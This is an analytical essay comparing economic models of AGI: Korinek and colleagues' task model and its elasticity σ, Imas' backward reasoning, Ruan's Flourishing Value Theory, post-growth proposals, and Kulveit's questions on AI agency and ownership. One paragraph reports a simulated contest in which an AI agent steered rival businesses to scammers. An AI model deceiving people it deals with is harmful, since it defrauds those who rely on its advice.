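Korinek and colleagues' model of the American economy up to 2030, published by the Anthropic Institute, comes from the same tradition. It divides work into tasks that either people or capital can do. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, how much it improves each task, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

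Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers led to roughly the middle scenario, in which GDP is 8% higher by 2030. They acknowledge that the model leaves out, among other things, catastrophes, politics, financial crises and the chance that lost wages depress spending. They stop at 2030 mainly because the model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

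Even in such an open model, one number can matter enormously. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose that machines start doing part of the economy's work for free, and a fraction h still needs people. In a simplified version of the model, output is then multiplied by

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If half the work still needs people, output doubles when σ is 0, because the same workers can concentrate on half as many tasks. It quadruples when σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, and grows without limit as σ approaches 1. They report that published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. Readers can test other values, but changing σ or any other number in the model can't show what would happen if AIs spent income on themselves.

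In the discussion Patel hosted, Imas argued that scenarios are more useful than any one economist's forecast. Around 1820, the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would take over the work of his day and leave people unemployed. Imas said Ricardo was right that machines would take over that work. Yet in 2026 a larger share of Americans of prime working age had jobs than at any time except around 2000. As machine-made goods became cheaper, people spent more on services, which created jobs Ricardo hadn't foreseen.

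Imas therefore prefers to start from an outcome and work backwards. For example, he might suppose that labour's share of income has fallen to zero, then ask what could have caused it. The answer shows which data economists should collect now, and he thinks they have far too little data on how demand responds to prices and which jobs are appearing or disappearing. He used this method to find the conditions required for a widely read scenario in which automation shrinks the economy. Trammell told him these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that the exercise was meant to show that.

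Kulveit's worry about choosing a model to fit an intuition also applies to working backwards, because with so many models available, an economist can probably find one that leads to any outcome. Working backwards is informative when every model that leads to the outcome needs a strange assumption, as with the shrinking economy. It also assumes that the description of the outcome is clear. "Labour's share is zero" is a clear premise only if people still agree on what counts as labour and whose income to include. Imas also acknowledged that neither his models nor Trammell's contain any political economy.

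### Beginning with what is valuable

Ruan, who works at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, thinks economists should first settle what an economy is supposed to achieve. Flourishing Value Theory, which Ruan proposed in August 2026, starts from four separations that AGI could cause or widen:

- Production could separate from human labour, so that wages no longer give most people a claim on what the economy makes.
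- Prices could separate further from benefits to society.
- Satisfying people's preferences could separate from their well-being, if AI shapes the preferences.
- Output could separate from flourishing, if people become richer but less healthy, less free or more isolated.

The theory defines the value of an action as the difference it makes to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Who gains and who loses also matters, and the gains must stay within social and planetary limits. Some losses can't be offset. An AI service that manipulated its users would fail the test however much they enjoyed it.

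Ruan compares two firms that install the same AI, halve their labour hours per unit of output and increase profits. One quickly dismisses staff and uses AI to monitor the rest. The other introduces the change in stages, shares the profits and shortens the working week. The firms rank about equally on productivity and profit, but the second can rank higher under Flourishing Value Theory. However, the comparison doesn't show that the second firm's workers would do better, because it assumes they are treated better. It also doesn't show whether the second firm could survive if the first used its savings to cut prices. Economists could use a standard model of competition to address that question.

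The theory deliberately has no equations. Ruan wants people to agree on whose interests count, which harms are unacceptable and who gets to decide before anyone writes a formula. This makes the moral choices easy to see, but it often leaves the result open. Suppose an app improves its users' health by 3 points and reduces their control over their lives by 2. The app does good if both count equally, but harm if control counts double. Ruan accepts that some options will have no agreed ranking, and argues that it is better to debate the weights in public than to let a company choose them privately.

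According to Ruan, the theory will be scientifically useful only if its claims are testable. One proposal is to introduce AI in some workplaces and not in others, then track workers' health, relationships and sense of control for years, as well as their pay. These trials would show how AI affects people, but an economist could run them without the theory. No trial could show that flourishing is the right goal. A few of the theory's propositions are predictions, such as that prices will become a worse guide to the benefits of knowledge as copying it gets cheaper. Standard economics already predicts this, for the same reason that plentiful water is cheap despite its benefits.

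### The post-growth proposal

O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth movement, whose members think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that an AI developed in an economy devoted to growth is likely to pursue growth too, at people's expense. They would replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several separate standards at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. The standards come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner edge marks the least that people need and outer edge the most that the planet can bear.

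Their policies include caps on resource use, a job guarantee, not-for-profit or public ownership of AI laboratories, and a preference for AI tools over AI agents. They also suggest that AGI might plan production well enough for societies to distribute goods by need instead of price. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a similar possibility using standard economics, but stress the danger of concentrated power.

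Some post-growth claims can be tested. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs rated most automatable in 2013 tended to be less satisfying. With ratings from 2023, this pattern weakened or reversed. O'Neill and colleagues also expect AI's efficiency gains to increase resource use unless governments impose caps. Their central claim, that AGI would be much less dangerous in a post-growth economy, has not yet been modelled. One difficulty is that a country that restrained its own AI would still have to compete with countries that didn't.

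The post-growth proposal says it is too early for a full economics of AGI. As a next step, it suggests using two existing ecological models, EUROGREEN and COMPASS, to study AI scenarios. These track social and environmental effects that most growth models omit. The proposal would then yield predictions by adapting models that economists already have.

### Testing the two approaches

Adapted models are easier to test in the near future. By 2031, data on output, wages and unemployment should have ruled out at least some of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. But even if an adapted model predicts well up to 2030, that would be weak evidence that it can describe a world with AGI, because a concept can work well until the condition it depends on disappears.

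Models built from first principles can still make predictions. Growiec's hardware–software framework starts from physics and yields forecasts of growth. Perrier's theorems start from the question of who counts, and state when markets serve those who count efficiently. O'Neill and colleagues and Ruan mostly offer standards for judging an economy, which forecasters also need to judge whether one future is better than another. But these standards can't replace forecasts, because they don't measure how likely an outcome is.

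Both approaches have hidden assumptions, and so do the critics. Kulveit suggests that AI may make buying and selling nearly frictionless. One reader expects the opposite, because AI agents will make fraud easier. This reader cites a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses in which rivals asked an AI agent for good suppliers and it gave them scammers' contact details. Another reader thinks Kulveit should have added market power to his list, since most models assume no company can dominate a market and AI may make domination more likely.

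Equations help to expose some of these assumptions. Anyone who reads Korinek and colleagues can find σ and argue about it. Questions that the equations leave out are harder to notice. Economists can easily raise such questions in prose, but readers often can't work out how much the answers matter.

### What journals and funders reward

Growiec, who has tried to publish a new framework, says that publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk. A small change to an established model is much easier to publish, even if it is of little use for understanding AGI. Kulveit adds that academics also gain attention from surprising conclusions. They therefore have an incentive to look for surprising results in familiar models.

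This is one economist's experience, and journals may have good reasons for caution, since reviewers can check a familiar model more reliably. The NBER volume shows that well-known economists can publish unusual work when editors ask for it. But a young researcher without such an invitation takes a bigger risk by questioning the definition of capital than by changing its quantity in an existing model.

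Money and earlier commitments can also influence what people conclude. The Anthropic Institute belongs to a company that sells AI, and Microsoft helps fund the NBER programme behind the volume. Ruan's theory is the justification for Return on Flourishing, a measure Ruan helped develop. O'Neill and colleagues list the eight degrowth policies that researchers propose most often and find all of them relevant to AI. Kulveit accuses economists of starting from a conclusion and finding a model to support it, an accusation that could apply equally to people who want a new economics.

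Whether to adapt existing models or build new ones therefore depends on the question. To estimate how fast output could grow, economists can keep the standard concepts and follow Cunningham's advice to enter AGI literally. To work out who would benefit, they have to reconsider who can own and consume things. They can sometimes do this within an existing model, as Korinek and Lockwood do when they let an AI with its own goals own all the capital in an AK economy.

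### What a modeller should state

Kulveit asks economists to answer four questions about any model of the future: whether AIs are agents, how the model treats AI consumption, whether AIs own capital, and what system of government the economy would need. Existing models already contain answers, even where these are unstated.

| Model | Are AIs agents? | Do AIs consume? | Who owns the capital? | What does the government have to do? |
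|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | No, AI is a use of compute | No | People | Protect property and competition |
| Trammell and Patel | Only on behalf of their owners | No | People, directly or through organisations | Protect property, and tax it if inequality is to fall |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Yes, with goals of their own | Yes, but it doesn't count towards welfare | An AI | Tax the AI |
| Korinek and colleagues | No, AI is a use of capital | No | People | Carry on much as now until 2030 |

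To describe agency, the modeller should state whether the AIs pursue goals of their own and, if they act for somebody, for whom. If the result depends on competition, the modeller should also state whether copies of one AI make decisions separately. For consumption, the model should specify whether resources that AIs use for their own ends count towards GDP, welfare, or neither. For ownership, it should specify who receives the income and who can redirect it, because the legal owner may be a foundation that no living person controls. For governance, it should specify who enforces property rights and collects taxes, and why the AIs or their owners would comply.

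The modeller should then vary each answer and report how the result changes. In the first AK example, people consume 40 of the 50 units of output and the economy grows at 5%. If AIs owned half the machines and saved at the same rate, growth would still be 5%, but people would consume 20 units. If courts stopped enforcing people's claims, growth could continue at 5% while people consumed nothing.
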